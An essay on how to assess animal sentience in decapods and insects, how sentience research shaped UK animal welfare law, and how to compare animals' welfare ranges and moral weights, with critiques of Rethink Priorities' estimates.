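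The criteria also overlap. An animal cannot have pathways from its nociceptors to integrative brain regions unless it has both, so any animal that meets criterion 3 also meets 1 and 2. It gets a grade of "substantial" from anatomy alone, even without any evidence from its behaviour. Nicola Clayton, who tested memory in scrub jays and wrote the review's foreword, wondered whether criteria 4 and 8 also overlap, since both involve painkillers.

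The reviewers defend the scheme as a rule of thumb, and they checked it against clear cases. Laboratory rats meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish and sea anemones do not convincingly meet any. Almost any sensible list of criteria could separate rats from jellyfish, so this check gives much less reason to trust the difference between meeting three criteria and meeting five.

### Judging 15,000 species by a few

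Birch and colleagues argue that if each of the 15,000 decapod species were graded separately, most would get the lowest grade merely because nobody had tested them. People have never demanded separate evidence for each species of mammal, and much of the evidence about mammalian sentience comes from laboratory rats.

The comparison with mammals only partly holds, because all mammals share the neocortex, while decapod brains vary much more. Crabs seem to combine information mainly in the hemiellipsoid bodies, and lobsters in the accessory lobes. Even among crabs, the laboratory that found effects of morphine and naloxone in one species could not reproduce them in another. The inference from octopuses to nautiluses is weaker still, because nautiluses lack the brain structures that octopuses use for learning and memory.

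Where a trait appears on the family tree is a better guide than the name of a group. Meghan Barrett, one of the insect reviewers, uses this reasoning in the discussion of *Short research summary* (Barrett, Chittka and colleagues). Pathways from nociceptors to integrative brain regions occur both in insects that metamorphose completely, such as flies, and in insects that do not, such as cockroaches, so the trait is likely to be widespread. Beetles are more closely related to flies than cockroaches are, so they probably have these pathways too, and their low score probably reflects a lack of studies.

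Neither review found an animal that clearly failed a criterion. Birch and colleagues explain that they were asked about animals that already seemed likely to be sentient. One reader of the insect summary complained that its tables therefore mainly showed how much good research existed. Barrett replied that animals can fail the criteria. Sponges have no neurons, so they fail the first three.

Her other example was the worm *C. elegans*. Scientists have mapped all the connections among its neurons, and the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine concluded from this map that the worm lacks integrative brain regions. Andrews used the same criteria and reached the opposite conclusion. More experiments might not settle the disagreement, because it is partly about how much a brain must combine information to count as integrative.

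The bottom grade puts nautiluses together with sponges. Reviewers could avoid this by reporting how many criteria were met, failed and unresolved. Nautiluses would have 1 met, 0 failed and 7 unresolved, while sponges would have at least 3 failed.

### Two declarations

Groups of scientists have also given verdicts in signed statements. The Cambridge Declaration of 2012 states that "the weight of evidence" shows that humans are not the only animals with "the neurological substrates that generate consciousness".

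Forty scientists and philosophers initially signed the New York Declaration, according to Fenton's *The NY Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024). A signatory's post, *"New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness" signed* (2024), reproduces the text, which makes stronger claims about some animals than about others.

| Animals | Cambridge, 2012 | New York, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals and birds | Have the neurological substrates | "strong scientific support" for conscious experience |
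| Octopuses | Have the neurological substrates | "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience |
| Reptiles, amphibians and fish | Not named | "at least a realistic possibility" |
| Decapods and insects | Not named in the main statement | "at least a realistic possibility" |

The New York Declaration makes a more cautious claim about octopuses than the 2012 statement did, though people often describe it as the bolder of the two because it covers more animals and adds that it is "irresponsible" to ignore a realistic possibility of consciousness when making decisions that affect an animal. The 2012 statement also went further in a footnote than in its main text, according to a comment on *Announcing The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*. The footnote claimed "very strong evidence" that decapods and insects have the neurological substrates of consciousness too, and explained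 that nobody had given a talk about them at the conference.

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau thinks the New York Declaration overstates the evidence. In *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* (Lau, 2024), he argues that this could hold back the search for more accurate ways of assessing consciousness. In the original article in The Transmitter, he wrote that "it's not at all clear" that strong scientific support exists for phenomenal consciousness in birds. He also objected that the signatories had publicised their claims through the media without putting them through rigorous peer review.

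Lau has a point about birds. The best-known brain evidence comes from Nieder's two crows, whose neural activity may have reflected a decision rather than an experience. How strong the support looks depends on whether similar behaviour and brain connections count as evidence of experience or only of the abilities that usually accompany it. Lau's objection weakens the claim about insects less, because a possibility can be realistic even when the support for it is weak.

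He was right to worry about publicity. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) presents a realistic possibility as a fact. Some of the scientists at the launch also had doubts. The Hill's *It's 'irresponsible' to ignore widespread consciousness across animal world* reports that they had a sometimes heated debate about whether to release a statement at all.

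By November 2026 nearly 600 academics had signed. This is good evidence that many experts take insect consciousness seriously, but not of what experts in general believe, because those who disagreed had no opposing statement to sign.

### What to do while the answer is uncertain

The philosophers Irina Mikhalevich and Russell Powell argue that it is better to credit too many animals with sentience than too few. They write that "the costs of falsely attributing sentience to animals are minor", whereas wrongly denying it causes a great deal of needless suffering. Veit and Huebner (2026) agree in *Drawing the Boundaries of Animal Sentience*.

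Some precautions are easy to take. Crump and colleagues suggest that scientists use no more insects than an experiment needs, and look for ways to anaesthetise them before invasive procedures. Even sceptics about insect pain have endorsed some of their suggestions. Other precautions could do serious harm. Mosquitoes have the same "strong" grade as flies, and the malaria they spread kills around 600,000 people a year. If a rule to protect insects led to less mosquito control, and mosquitoes turned out to feel nothing, people would have died for no benefit. Strict rules on fruit fly research might also push some scientists back to mice, which are much more likely to suffer.

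How bad a false positive is therefore depends on what people do about it. Birch builds his precautionary framework around this point in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if we know enough about the animal to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. Scientists need to agree only that the possibility is realistic, not that the animal is sentient. Birch calls this agreement a scientific meta-consensus.

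If an animal is a candidate for sentience, people have a duty to consider which precautions would be proportionate. Birch proposes that a proportionate precaution is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than reasonably necessary, and consistent with how we treat similar risks.

We can apply these tests to a lobster in a restaurant. Requiring the cook to stun it electrically violates nobody's basic rights. But stunning alone may not be adequate, because Birch and colleagues found that it reduces but does not eliminate the nervous system's response to boiling water. The cook could also split the stunned lobster from head to tail, which should take a skilled person less than 10 seconds. Using a home freezer would be much worse, since the lobster can take over an hour to die. If stunning and splitting are enough, a ban on eating lobster is more than the risk requires.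 Requiring both would also be consistent with existing law, which requires stunning for most farmed mammals.

Someone who thinks that killing a sentient animal for food is wrong will reject that conclusion. Birch does not think scientists have any special authority to settle such disagreements, so he would leave them to citizens' panels, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear from experts and then judge which precautions are proportionate. A panel can be badly briefed, and its members may put their own eating habits ahead of the interests of lobsters, though a committee of scientists could have the same bias.

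West (2026), in *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, accepts Birch's aim that the public should authorise every significant moral judgement, but argues that his framework requires scientists who are not accountable to the public to make some of them. Under Birch's definition of a sentience candidate, scientists must estimate how likely it is that flies feel pain and also decide whether it would be "irresponsible" to ignore that chance, which is a moral question. If they decide it would not be, the question of precautions may never reach a panel.

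West proposes replacing the meta-consensus with formal expert elicitation, an established method of collecting expert opinions that makes their value judgements visible. Typically, each expert privately gives a probability with reasons, the group discusses the differences, and each expert then revises the estimate. An organiser could report, for example, that estimates for flies ranged from 5% to 70%, and the public could decide whether that was enough. This would be an improvement because it would show disagreements, like the one between Lau and the signatories, that a single phrase hides. The estimates would still depend on who was chosen for the panel, and a panel full of signatories would give higher numbers.

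### How small a chance is too small?

Jeff Sebo asks for less evidence than Birch does. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), he argues that a being deserves some moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it matters. He compares this to drunk driving. The driver will probably not hit anyone but still has a duty to consider the chance of killing a pedestrian. If there is a similar chance that an animal can suffer, then hurting it carries a similar chance of seriously harming someone, and it would be odd to ignore that risk while taking the driver's seriously.

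In a 2023 article, Sebo and Robert Long gave one in a thousand as an example of a chance of sentience high enough to count. Few people who have read the insect reviews could be confident that the chance for flies is lower. Sebo can also accept giving insects far less weight than people, since he argues only that they should get some.

Nobody can estimate such small chances reliably. We know roughly how often drunk drivers kill people, but we have no record of how often animals like sponges have turned out to be sentient. An estimate of one in a thousand for a sponge could just as easily be one in a million, and those numbers fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Birch avoids this problem by asking for evidence instead of a probability, and by requiring that we know what might harm the animal. His approach is easier to apply, but it could lead us to neglect an animal that suffers in ways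 nobody has studied. Sebo's argument gives us a reason to study such animals, even when we don't yet know how to help them.

### What the law changed in Britain

On 19 November 2021 the UK government announced that it would extend its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill, which already covered vertebrates, to all cephalopods and decapods. LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reports that this followed the findings of Birch's team. The team had advised against protecting only octopuses and true crabs, because the difference in evidence was small and probably reflected which animals scientists had chosen to study. The Act therefore also covered nautiluses and penaeid shrimps, even though they had the lowest grade.

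The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 set up the Animal Sentience Committee, which can report on whether ministers properly considered a policy's effects on animal welfare. Ministers have to respond to its reports. The Act does not regulate how people treat animals such as crabs, so the rules that bind farmers, cooks and scientists are in other, mostly older laws. The table shows which of these laws include the new animals, according to the committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'* (2026).

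| Law | Cephalopods | Decapods |
|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Yes | No |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006, on cruelty and the duty of care | No | No |
| Welfare of Farmed Animals (England) Regulations 2007 | No | No |
| Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 | No | No |

Regulations on killing animals forbid avoidable pain in invertebrates, but there is no guidance on what that means for a crab or an octopus. Scientists still need no licence or ethical review under the 1986 Act to inject acid into a crab's leg, although experiments of this kind helped persuade the government that crabs are sentient.

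In January 2026 the committee recommended using the 2022 Act's definition of an animal in all these laws and setting up a clear process for reviewing new evidence. But the next month the Animal Sentience Committee (2026) told a parliamentary committee that this was an opinion, not a formal report, so the government did not have to respond.

On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals published an open letter, which Veit (2026) reproduces in *Breaking News*. They asked ministers to give the animals in the 2022 Act appropriate protection under other laws, especially the Animal Welfare Act and the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act. They also asked for a transparent process for deciding when evidence about other animals should trigger a formal review. Ministers can already add animals to the 2022 Act, but they have no guidance on when to do so.

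The signatories cite the New York Declaration as finding a realistic possibility of "sentience" in insects. The declaration refers to "conscious experience", which is sentience only in the broad sense. The difference could matter in law, because ministers can extend the Animal Welfare Act to other animals only if scientific evidence satisfies them that those animals are "capable of experiencing pain or suffering". Birch and colleagues thought that cephalopods and decapods met this standard. A minister could accept a realistic possibility that flies see the world consciously and still doubt that they can feel pain or suffer.

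The review by Gibbons and colleagues is more useful here, because it is about pain. If a grade of "strong" triggered a formal review, adult flies and cockroaches would already qualify. But farms raise black soldier flies for animal feed mostly as larvae, and young flies reached only "substantial". According to the committee's summary, the Animal Welfare Act also excludes larval forms, so adding flies to it might protect very few farmed flies.

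## Comparing how much different animals count

A charity that accepts that hens and shrimps are both sentient still has to decide which to help first. To do so, it needs some idea of how much an hour of a hen's pain matters compared with an hour of a shrimp's or a person's.

One animal's pain might count for more than another's for two reasons. The animal may be able to feel worse, which would give it a wider welfare range (the distance between the best and the worst an individual can feel or fare at a given time). Or it may have a higher moral status, so that the same amount of pain matters more. No experiment could show that equal suffering matters more in people than in hens, though evidence from brains and behaviour could show that people are able to suffer more.

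To allow for both, we can multiply:

*moral importance = amount of welfare × moral status*

Suppose the worst pain a hen can feel is half as intense as the worst a person can feel. Someone who gives hens the same status as people would count the hen's worst hour half as much as the person's. Someone who gives hens half the status of people would count it a quarter as much. Lowering a hen's status just because she feels less would count the same difference twice, since her pain has already been counted as less intense.

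A wider range of feeling does not make every experience more important. If a pinprick feels exactly the same to a hen and a person, it is the same amount of pain, even if the person could feel much worse in other circumstances.

### Does equal pain count equally?

Under Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration, a mouse's pain counts for less than a person's only if the mouse feels less of it. He thinks this is sometimes the case, and expects, for example, that a person dying of cancer would suffer more than a mouse would, because the person remembers more and knows what is happening.

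In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that some individuals have a higher moral status than others. He thinks individuals matter morally because they can fare well or badly and can make rational choices. These capacities come in degrees, so he expects individuals who have more of them to count for more, unless there is some special reason otherwise. He suggests that there may be only about six levels of status, and that in practice we would usually assign an animal's level by its species or a larger group it belongs to.

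Kagan's best case against equal status concerns inequality. Suppose a mouse's welfare can reach at most 10 and a person's can reach 100. The mouse is at 9 and the person is at 10. Many people believe we should give priority to whoever is worse off, which here means the mouse, although it has nearly everything a mouse's life can offer and the person's life is wretched. Kagan finds this impossible to take seriously. If we adjust for status, the mouse no longer comes first. For example, if the mouse has a tenth of a person's status, its 9 might be equivalent to a person's 90.

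The example is powerful, but it counts only against people who combine equal status with priority for the worse off. A utilitarian can reject that priority. Others can judge how badly off someone is by comparing their life with the best one open to them, which would give the person priority without making any pain count for less. The philosopher Tatjana Višak concludes instead that a theory of welfare must be wrong if it puts mice so far below people.

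The argument from species overlap is also an objection to graded moral status. If a mouse counts for less because it cannot plan or reflect on itself, a baby or an adult with a severe cognitive disability seems to count for less too. If there are only a few levels of status, a physicist and a postman can share one, but someone who will never speak or plan would still seem to belong on a lower one. Kagan has proposed that such people gain status because they could have been full persons, but it is hard to see why that should change how much their pain matters now.

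Equal consideration seems the better view for pain, since being able to write novels does not make a person's toothache matter more. Graded status is more plausible when the question is whom we may kill or control, because the abilities Kagan lists affect what an individual loses when it dies or someone else runs its life.

### What an animal loses by dying

Pain is bad because of how it feels, whereas a painless death is bad, if at all, because of what it takes away from the animal. We therefore can't work out how bad it is to kill a hen from an estimate of how intensely she can suffer.

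The American philosopher Jeff McMahan bases an individual's interest in continuing to live on how much good its future would contain. He discounts that good if the individual has only weak psychological connections to its future self, such as memories, plans and lasting desires. He calls the discounted interest a "time-relative interest". An animal that remembers little and plans nothing has a weaker time-relative interest in continuing to live, even if it has many pleasant years ahead.

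An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a hen's welfare range is a third of a person's and that both have equally good lives by their own standards. A person who dies loses 40 good years, which we multiply by 0.9 for a strong connection to the future, giving 36. A hen who dies loses five years, worth 1.67 human years, which we multiply by 0.2 for a weak connection, giving 0.33. The person's death is about 108 times as bad as the hen's, although an hour of the person's worst pain is only three times as bad as an hour of the hen's worst pain.

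McMahan's account has the awkward implication that a newborn who dies may be harmed less than a 20-year-old who dies, despite losing more years, because newborns also have weak connections to their future selves. Someone who rejects the discount for this reason would still weigh the two deaths in the example at 24 to 1, because the hen has fewer years to lose and a narrower range.

One can also think a person's death is worse than an animal's while giving both equal moral status. Elizabeth Harman takes this view. She argues that death harms a person more than a cat because it defeats the person's plans and takes away the chance to say goodbye. So people who disagree about moral status often agree in practice about which death is worse.

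### Estimating a welfare range

The most detailed attempt to estimate welfare ranges comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors and charities. Its team, which included philosophers, psychologists and specialists in insects and fish, worked on the estimates from May 2021 to October 2022 and published figures for 11 farmed species in January 2023.

The team assumed that only pleasure and pain affect welfare (hedonism) and that equal amounts of welfare count equally. Under these assumptions, an animal's moral weight at a given moment depends only on how good or bad it can feel. The team set the human range of feeling at 1 and expressed other animals' ranges as fractions of it.

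They use hens to show how such a fraction works. If a hen's range is 10% of a person's, hers runs from −5 to 5 on a scale where a person's runs from −50 to 50. In a conventional cage she is halfway to her worst state, at −2.5, and in a cage-free barn she is a quarter of the way there, at −1.25. Moving to the barn gains her 1.25 points, which is 2.5% of the distance from neutral to the best human state, so a year in the barn instead of the cage is worth 0.025 years of healthy human life.

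This calculation assumes that a hen can feel as good as she can feel bad. If her range went from −9 to 1 instead, it would still be 10 points wide, but the same reform would gain her 2.25 points and be worth 0.045 years.

Nobody can measure how intense a hen's feelings are, so the researchers looked for proxies, which are traits that might be related to intensity. They chose these by asking what feelings are for. Feelings might help an animal recognise what is good or bad for it, compare options, or learn. If so, animals that have richer emotions, make more complex decisions or represent the world in more complex ways might also have more intense feelings. *The Welfare Range Table* lists more than 90 such traits, including reversal learning, parental care, and behaviour that looks like anxiety or panic.

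The team searched the scientific literature for each trait in each species. They then chose one of four verdicts: the animal likely had the trait, they leaned towards thinking it did, they leaned towards thinking it didn't, or it likely lacked it. They wrote "unknown" when they found no relevant research. Each verdict except "unknown" stood for a range of probabilities that the animal had the trait, such as 0 to 0.25 for "likely lacked it".

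The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to add up their scores. For example, a hypothetical animal might be scored on four proxies. It likely has two of them (0.875 each, using the middle of the range), and the evidence leans towards it having a third (0.625). Nobody has studied the fourth, so it scores 0. The total is 2.375 out of 4, or 0.59. If later research showed that the animal likely had the fourth trait too, its score would rise to 0.81, even though the animal had not changed.

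The researchers built several models that combined the proxies in different ways, and ran simulations to get a distribution of possible ranges. They also allowed for the possibility that some animals experience more in a second than people do, based on the speed at which a flickering light starts to look steady to the animal. They thought there was about a 70% chance that species differ in how fast they experience time in a way that matters morally, and about a 40% chance that flicker speeds roughly track this, so they made only a partial adjustment.

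Finally, they adjusted for the probability of sentience. An animal with a 50% chance of being sentient, and a welfare range of 0.4 if it is, has an expected welfare range of 0.2. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the technical note, gives average probabilities of sentience of 0.43 for crabs, 0.29 for black soldier flies and 0.07 for the worm *C. elegans*.

### The published figures

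The table shows the 2023 estimates for six animals, adjusted for sentience. A person would score 1. The last column shows averages from *Weighing Animal Welfare*, the 2024 book on the project. The philosopher Bob Fischer led the project and edited the book.

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Average in the 2024 book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.44 |
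| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.40 |
| Octopuses | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 | 0.27 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.24 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | – |
| Shrimps | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.27 or 0.08 |

The book's averages come from Grilo (2025), *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*. Grilo gives 0.27 for shrimps, but readers of the book have also quoted 0.08.

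The 95th percentile for chickens is more than 400 times the 5th, and the interval for shrimps runs from zero to above the human value. The medians compare how intensely members of different species can feel at a given moment. They leave out lifespan and everything else that might make a life valuable, so they do not mean that one person is worth three chickens.

Rethink Priorities puts more trust in rough comparisons, though it considers even these uncertain. If hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it gives a 0.65 probability that people and the farmed vertebrates it studied have welfare ranges within a factor of 10 of one another. It gives a 0.6 probability that the invertebrates are all within a factor of 100 of those vertebrates.

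The book used only three models. *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (Brobin, 2026) reports that one adds up 48 behavioural proxies, another uses numbers and densities of neurons, and a third, the equality model, gives every species the same range. The team weighted them 60%, 30% and 10%, respectively. In 2023 they had left out the equality model because critics could accuse them of biasing the results in favour of animals. Its 10% weight guarantees every species an average range of at least 0.1 before the adjustment for sentience, which may partly explain why some of the lower estimates rose.

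No new set of estimates seems to have appeared since. In 2025 Nick Laing, who runs an organisation that helps people, called for one in *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?*. Fischer said that year that the team stood behind only what it had published in the book. Replying to Brobin in June 2026, he called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own.

### A thousand hours of pain

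Suppose that 100 chickens each spend 10 hours in severe pain, halfway between neutral and the worst a chicken can feel. If equal pain counts equally, hours of pain add up, and each species can feel as bad as it can feel good, then this is as bad as one person spending a certain number of hours halfway between neutral and the worst a person can feel. That number is 1,000 multiplied by the chicken's welfare range.

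A common alternative is the ratio of neuron counts. Grilo uses 0.22 billion neurons for a chicken and 86 billion for a person, which gives a ratio of 0.0026. The chicken figure fits a 2016 study by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, who found about 221 million neurons in the brain of a red junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor.

| How we convert | Chicken's range | Equivalent human hours |
|---|---|---|
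| Published 5th percentile | 0.002 | 2 |
| Published median | 0.332 | 332 |
| Published 95th percentile | 0.869 | 869 |
| Ratio of neuron counts | 0.0026 | 2.6 |

Switching from the median to the neuron ratio cuts the answer by a factor of about 130. The whole difference comes from assuming that the worst pain an animal can feel is proportional to its number of neurons. Doubts about whether chickens are sentient matter much less, since halving the probability that they are would only halve the answer.

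The neuron ratio is close to the bottom of the published interval partly because one of the 2023 models used neuron counts. Without that model, the 5th percentile for pigs would rise from 0.005 to 0.20.

Someone unsure which conversion is right might give the median and the neuron ratio a 50% chance each and take the average, 0.167. A thousand chicken-hours would then equal 167 human hours. Even someone 90% sure of the neuron ratio would get 36 hours, because the median is so much larger that it still makes up most of the average.

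But the average depends on whose pain we use as the unit. An hour of the person's pain equals either 3 or 391 chicken-hours, which average to 197, so a thousand chicken-hours equal only about 5 human hours. This is a version of the two envelopes problem, and here the choice of unit changes the answer more than thirtyfold even though the evidence is the same.

*Welfare and moral weights* argues for using human welfare as the unit because the kinds of welfare we value directly are ones we know from our own experience. That seems right for pain, since we know roughly how bad a broken leg is for us but are unsure how bad it is for a chicken. But people who quote an average moral weight should still say which unit they used.

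### Do more neurons mean more pain?

Neuron counts are an attractive way to compare animals because scientists can measure them, they do not depend on how much anyone has studied a species' behaviour, and they roughly match most people's ranking of animals. They also avoid giving an animal with a tiny brain a high score just because it passes many behavioural tests.

It is hard to explain why more neurons would make pain worse. Brobin summarises the case against neuron counts made by Adam Shriver, who worked on the project. Many neurons may serve functions unrelated to feeling, such as arithmetic. Neurons also differ in size, firing rate and number of connections, so two animals with equal counts could have very different capacities for pain.

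Weighting animals' pain in strict proportion to their number of neurons also gives strange results. In 2014 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. An elephant's pain would then count for three times as much as a person's. Counting only neurons in the cortex has a similar problem. In 1997 Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Gundersen found that men had about 16% more of these than women on average, so the same pain would count for about 16% more in an average man than in an average woman.

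A better argument for neuron counts is that a larger brain might have *more* experience rather than more intense experience. We see more with two eyes open than with one, though nothing looks brighter. Phil Trammell has suggested that a person's and a fly's experiences could be equally intense but very different in size. Others have suggested that a large brain contains many conscious subsystems, each with its own feelings. Either idea would give a reason to count neurons, but neither shows that the amount of experience grows in proportion to the count, and the second is highly controversial.

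The disagreement is clearer if we suppose that the welfare range is the neuron ratio raised to some power. A chicken's range is 0.0026 with a power of 1 and 0.05 with a power of 0.5. Grilo found that a power of 0.188 fits the book's estimates fairly well, and it gives chickens 0.33. The result depends heavily on the power, which nobody knows how to measure. The good fit does not show that neurons produce intensity, because animals with more neurons also tend to have more of the abilities on the list of proxies.

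Neuron counts should probably have some influence on how much an animal counts, since an animal with very few neurons may be unable to feel. Scaling pain in direct proportion to neuron count is much harder to defend.

### Memory, dread and perspective

Complex minds can suffer in ways that simple ones cannot. A prisoner who expects torture tomorrow suffers today, and may suffer again years later when a noise reminds them of it. A parent whose child dies may blame themselves, in addition to feeling whatever grief other animals can feel. So a person's worst suffering may be worse than that of an animal that feels only the injury.

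But understanding can also make pain easier to bear, and the dog at the vet's lacks that comfort. Simpler animals may also have evolved to feel worse pain. Pain teaches animals what to avoid, and an animal that learns slowly may need a stronger signal. If so, people could have milder pains than most animals. But severe pain is distracting, so evolution should also limit it in an animal that has to run from predators. Neither argument seems strong enough to support a numerical estimate.

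An ability to imagine torture may widen a person's welfare range, while an ability to see pain in perspective may keep the person away from the bottom of that range most of the time. People deciding between two real operations need to know how bad each one will be, as well as how bad it could get.

An animal can also have more kinds of feeling without having stronger ones. A person may be able to distinguish ten grades of pain where a crab can distinguish two, but this doesn't make the person's worst pain more intense, just as adding marks to a thermometer doesn't extend its range. Many of the behavioural proxies measure how finely an animal distinguishes or how flexibly it responds, which may not indicate how bad its worst feeling is.

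It seems a mistake, then, to multiply every human pain, even a burn from a hot stove, by a factor for intelligence. Where understanding, or the lack of it, adds suffering, we can count that suffering directly. We should include the whole day a person spends dreading an hour-long procedure, and the panic a dog feels throughout a car journey because it does not know where it is going.

### Did the researchers' choices favour animals?

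Laing (2024), in *Is RP’s Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, identifies four points at which he thinks the project leaned towards animals. He does not argue that any of the choices was wrong, but he estimates how much some of them may have raised the results:

| Choice | Possible effect on the estimates |
|---|---|
| A team with no public sceptics about animals' moral weight | Unclear |
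| Assuming hedonism | 1.5 to 10 times higher |
| Giving neuron counts little weight | 1.5 to 5 times higher |
| Treating a behaviour as equal evidence of feeling in animals and people | 2 to 10 times higher |

He thinks that together these could have made the median 5 to 500 times lower. A thousand chicken-hours would then correspond to somewhere from about 66 human hours down to 40 human minutes.

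The adjustment for hedonism should not apply to that example. If hedonism is false, people may have a wider range than chickens because they can also have knowledge, friendship and other goods that chickens lack. That matters for comparing whole lives, but our example compares only pain, and a chicken's broken leg does not hurt less because the chicken lacks friendship. Without the factor for hedonism, Laing's figures imply dividing by 3 to 50, which gives between 111 and 7 human hours. Rethink Priorities thinks rejecting hedonism should lower its estimates by about two thirds and not by much more.

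Laing's worry about behavioural proxies is the most serious. If a pig and a person both show anxiety, both get credit for the trait, even though the person's might be much worse. Brobin makes a similar point about social life, which is much more complex in bonobos than in shrimps. He adds that a longer list of narrower traits might lower the scores of simpler animals, and that adding up proxies is only one option. An animal with half the proxies scores 0.5 if we add them, but 0.125 if the range grows with the cube of that fraction.

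Fischer replied to Laing that the choices should be judged by whether they were mistaken, not by whom they favoured. He argued that a discount for animal anxiety needs a principled basis, or it will reproduce human prejudice. He also pointed out three choices that went against animals. The team gave no credit for abilities that people lack, such as sensing magnetic fields. It treated traits that nobody had studied as absent. It also included some brain measures that he thinks exaggerate the differences between species.

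Fischer is right that we cannot work out the correct number from a list of possible biases. Laing's multipliers also overlap, since giving more weight to neurons may already correct for overrating behaviour. But assuming no difference unless there is evidence of one is a substantial assumption when no test could detect a difference. Fischer acknowledges that the estimates make sense only if we accept both this approach to uncertainty and separate arguments for expecting small differences under hedonism.

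Laing's point about the team is harder to quantify. Fischer has said that he spent much of 12 years on animal issues, and Laing describes himself as biased towards people. A second team that included sceptics would be a better check than guessing how much the first team's sympathies influenced its work.

### When tiny animals outweigh everything else

Animals with small weights can still count for a lot in total because there are so many of them. 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* gives a figure of 24 billion farmed chickens alive at any one time. At the published median, they have about as much capacity for welfare as 8 billion people, nearly the whole human population. Grilo uses a figure of 230 billion farmed shrimps alive in 2020, which at a median of 0.031 would be equivalent to another 7 billion people.

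Many people would accept that. Grilo then extends the method to creatures the project was not designed to cover. He takes scores for nematode worms from two of its models and assumes a score of zero on all the others. Each worm still gets a welfare range of about 0.003. Since there are roughly 10²¹ worms, together they would have 400 million times as much capacity for welfare as all of humanity. Bacteria would have about ten million times as much as the worms, even with a sentience probability of less than half a percent.

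Part of the reason is that one of the models can hardly produce a very small number. It gives 37 traits equal weight, and an organism that likely lacks a trait still scores about 0.125 for it. One such score is enough to give a range of 0.003 if the organism is sentient. Grilo thinks the results for worms and microbes are far too high, but he expects effects on them to dominate anyway. He recommends expanding farmland to reduce the number of soil microbes, though he puts the chance that this would help at only about 50%.

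Fischer replies that nobody should extend the models to organisms whose probability of sentience is extremely low, since it is normal to limit a model to the cases it was built for. But the team has no precise cut-off for "extremely low", and excluding microbes does not solve the problem. Grilo estimates that soil ants and termites have more neurons than shrimps, and the project does cover shrimps.

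One could instead deny that small pleasures and pains always add up to large ones. The philosopher Jean Kazez suggests that it might make sense to save one chimpanzee over a boatload of squirrels, however many squirrels there are. This fits many people's intuitions. But imagine a series of animals from squirrels to chimpanzees, each slightly happier than the last. If enough animals of each kind can outweigh one of the next, then enough squirrels can outweigh a chimpanzee. To avoid that conclusion, we have to say that somewhere in the series, no number of one kind of animal can outweigh a single animal that is nearly identical to them.

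A more practical reply is that we can't decide what to do from capacity alone. The worms' total might be enormous, but if we don't know whether their lives are good or bad, we don't know whether to want more or fewer of them. Grilo's 50% illustrates this uncertainty. Farmed shrimps are different, because people choose how to kill them and could stun them first. A proportionate precaution requires a known way to help as well as a chance of sentience, so large numbers alone do not give worms priority over shrimps or people, though they are a reason to study worms.

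### Perhaps there is no single scale

Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton argued in 2020 that it makes no sense to ask whether one species is more conscious than another overall. They proposed five dimensions on which animals' experiences can vary:

- **Perceptual richness** is how much detail an animal consciously perceives. It differs between senses, so a dog may experience smells more richly than a person and colours less richly.
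- **Evaluative richness** is how wide a variety of good and bad feelings an animal has, and how finely it distinguishes between them.
- **Unity** is how far an animal's experiences at one moment belong to a single point of view. Birds lack the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of a human brain, and an octopus's arms do much of their own processing.
- **Temporality** is how far experiences form a continuous flow, and whether the animal can also call up its past or imagine its future, as scrub jays perhaps do.
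- **Selfhood** is how far an animal is aware of itself as distinct from the world around it.

An octopus might have a very rich sense of touch but little unity in its experience, while a jay might have more unity and a stronger sense of the past. There would then be no fact about which is more conscious overall.

This is a strong objection to ranking animals by general mental sophistication. It is a weaker objection to comparing their pain, because someone who wants to know how much an injury hurts can look mainly at the evaluative dimension and consider the others only when they affect the pain. Temporality may affect how long the pain lasts, and unity may affect whether an injured octopus has one pain or several that no single subject feels together. Evaluative richness is also different from intensity, since an animal with only a few kinds of feeling could still feel one of them very intensely.

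Comparing welfare is also difficult even along a single dimension. In *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, Heather Browning explains that the same data always allow more than one conclusion. Suppose one hen has twice as much stress hormone in her blood as another. She may feel worse, or she may feel equally bad and have a body that produces more of the hormone. If the hens are sisters in the same barn, we can reasonably assume that their bodies work the same way. That assumption is much weaker for a hen and a pig, and a hen and a shrimp may have no shared measure to compare.

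Defenders of welfare ranges can reply that people who refuse to compare animals still have to decide how to spend their money. A charity that ignores shrimps has in effect given them a weight of zero, and one that divides its budget equally has made a different comparison. An explicit number at least lets other people see the assumption and object to it. But they may remember the estimate of 0.332 and forget that its interval starts at 0.002.

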